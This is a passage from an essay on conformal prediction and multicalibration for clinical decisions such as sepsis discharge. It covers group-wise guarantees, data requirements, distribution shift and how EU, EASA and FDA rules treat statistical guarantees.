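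A researcher commenting on the February post reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. This suggests that sets whose size varies with the difficulty of the case are useful. It cannot show that the guarantee improved accuracy, since both groups had one.

People can also misread the sets. One commenter on the post worries that users will assume a single-label set is at least 90% reliable. If half of all patients get {0, 1}, which is always right, then the single-label sets, which are the ones a doctor would act on, need to be right only 80% of the time for overall coverage to reach 90%. Hullman suggests that a system could withhold very small sets if showing them did harm.

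Hullman was still cautious a year later, writing with Wu and colleagues in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that the value of prediction sets for human decisions "remains elusive" because the relation between coverage and decision makers' goals is unclear. They propose to study this relation with decision theory, which brings the question back to expected utility.

For yes-no events, calibrated probabilities have an advantage over prediction sets. If scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 1.5% of patients with a score of 1.5% develop sepsis, then treating the score as the true probability is the best rule among those that use only the score, whatever the relative harms of missed cases and false alarms. Two wards can therefore use the same score with different thresholds, such as 2% and 0.5%. A prediction set is built for one error rate, so it would have to be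 recomputed for the second ward.

### Groups that an average hides

Suppose that half the patients who score 1.9%, slightly below the threshold, are under 65 and have a 0.3% risk, while the other half are over 65 and have a 3.5% risk. The score is calibrated over all patients, and the hospital sends both groups home. This is the wrong decision for all of the older half, and neither a calibration plot nor a guarantee for the whole bin would reveal the error.

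A group-wise guarantee holds separately within each group on a list. For prediction sets, it requires

for every P and every group g on the list: Pr(Y ∈ S(X) | X ∈ g) ≥ 1 − α.

If the groups don't overlap, the hospital can calibrate each one separately. Usually they do overlap, since a patient can be over 65, female and diabetic.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the corresponding property for probabilities. A model is perfectly multicalibrated if, for every group g on the list and every score v that occurs in it,

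P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, X ∈ g) = v.

A developer can get close to it by repeated correction.

1. Search all combinations of group and score for one in which the event's frequency differs noticeably from the score.
2. Change the score of the patients in that combination to the frequency.
3. Repeat until no large difference remains.

In the example, the first pass might raise the 1.9% score to 3.5% for patients over 65. The next might change the younger patients' score to 0.3%. The hospital can then apply its 2% threshold to both groups.

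Corrections can undo one another when groups overlap, so it isn't obvious that the procedure ever stops. It does, because correcting a share w of all patients by an amount δ reduces the model's squared error by wδ². If the developer corrects only combinations with at least 1% of patients and a difference of at least five percentage points, each correction removes at least 0.000025. The squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative, so there are at most 40,000 corrections, and usually far fewer. (This argument assumes that the developer knows the true frequencies. With estimated ones, the developer needs enough data to avoid chasing chance differences.)

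That need for data is the main drawback. With ten bins and no groups, guaranteeing with 90% probability that all errors are within 0.1 takes about 2,700 patients. With 20 groups, there are 200 combinations of group and bin. If the smallest group has 5% of patients, spread evenly over the bins, each of its combinations has only 0.5% of all patients. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound then requires 415 patients per combination, or about 83,000 in total. As the discharge decision showed, an error bound of 0.1 is still too wide to be useful for a 2% threshold.

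Better methods reduce this burden but cannot remove it. Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, consider coverage over a family of groups. They measure the family's richness by its VC dimension d, the largest number of records that its groups can divide in every possible way. With n cases, no conformal method's coverage error can shrink faster than in proportion to √(d/n). If constants are ignored, reducing the error to one percentage point takes 10,000 cases for d = 1 and a million for d = 100. Duchi shows that a standard technique, quantile regression on a held-out data set, is already as good as possible in this sense.

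Group-wise guarantees are a fair answer to critics who judge all conformal methods by the simplest one. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (Hullman, 2024) lists that judgment as a misconception, along with the opposite error of supposing that conformal prediction gives each patient a guarantee. Hullman cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that describes conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The method uses personal information to build the prediction set, but the guarantee is still about many patients.

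The hospital also has to identify the right groups. If the patients at risk are those who take a particular drug, and the hospital lists groups only by age and sex, multicalibration may not improve their predictions. It also doesn't make the model better at distinguishing between patients. If the scores contain no information about patients with a rare blood disorder, the procedure may give all of them the group's average risk, say 3%, which is calibrated but means that none of them will be discharged.

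### False assurance

Premise 5 is the weakest. In Zhou and Wang's audit, certified thresholds failed up to three times as often as permitted when the test cases came from new groups. In the discharge example, if the new patients differ from the old ones by a total variation distance of just 0.01, the 1% bound from 300 event-free cases rises to the 2% threshold.

The decision can also cause the change, as Recht points out in his posts. The hospital needs to know how often patients develop sepsis after it sends them home. If the 300 earlier patients all stayed in hospital, nurses watched them and doctors may have treated early infections before they became sepsis. The absence of sepsis among them is then weak evidence about patients at home, and data from 30,000 such patients would be no more relevant. Once the hospital starts discharging these patients, it may also stop seeing their outcomes,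 because some will go to a different hospital.

A defender can fairly reply that model-based methods have the same problem. A Platt curve fitted to monitored patients is no more reliable for patients at home than a bin's frequency is. If both kinds of guarantee fail together, premise 5 gives no reason to prefer the weaker one. The reply holds for most fitted curves, but the braking-limit example shows that it doesn't hold for every model. Knowledge of how a system works can remain true when a change in the mix of cases would generally make a bin's frequency wrong.

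Another objection is that the phrase "distribution-free" encourages misplaced trust. Hullman finds medical papers that describe the conformal score as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as if it could detect a change in the population. Others cite methods for shifted data as if these needed no extra assumptions. Even the least demanding method she knows requires the user to specify which shifts to protect against, and she concludes that there is no "knowledge-free" way around the problem. A hospital that buys the software may not be told about the assumption, even though it is stated in every theorem.

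It is unclear how much harm this does. Hullman asks whether people with a slightly wrong guarantee are still better off than people with only the model's best guess, and nobody seems to have settled the question. A guarantee can also lapse after a shift without the error rate changing much. A reader of her post on medical decisions, who predicts individual health-insurance claims, expected Covid to ruin the coverage of his conformal intervals, but it stayed very good. This is one analyst's anecdote, and it concerns costs rather than life-threatening errors.

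### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning and the US guidance on AI in medical devices do not require distribution-free guarantees. One might expect regulators to demand these guarantees if safety-critical uses needed them.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical level and prescribes no statistical method. Article 9 is slightly more specific, because it requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. An exact upper limit on an error rate and an asymptotic interval would both suit that wording.

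The Act deals more fully with whether the data are representative. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the setting in which people will use the system. This requirement addresses premise 5, but the article gives no test for when data are representative enough.

None of these duties applies yet. The first were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

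The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to the argument. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) asks applicants for quantified bounds on generalisation, meaning how well a model's performance on its development data carries over to new data. It refers them to statistical learning theory, whose classical bounds are distribution-free and hold at every sample size. But EASA does not require such bounds, and for large networks they are often useless. A typical one is of order √(d/n), where d is now the model's VC dimension and n is the number of training cases, so it exceeds 1 if d is larger than n. A bound from separate test cases avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's size. EASA also asks applicants to define the system's operating conditions and show that their data cover them.

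The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers test on data independent of the development data, report performance with confidence intervals and give separate results for relevant groups of patients. Manufacturers could use either Clopper–Pearson or asymptotic intervals. The guidance also discusses how performance can change after a device reaches the market and suggests plans for monitoring it. Like all FDA guidance, it does not bind manufacturers.
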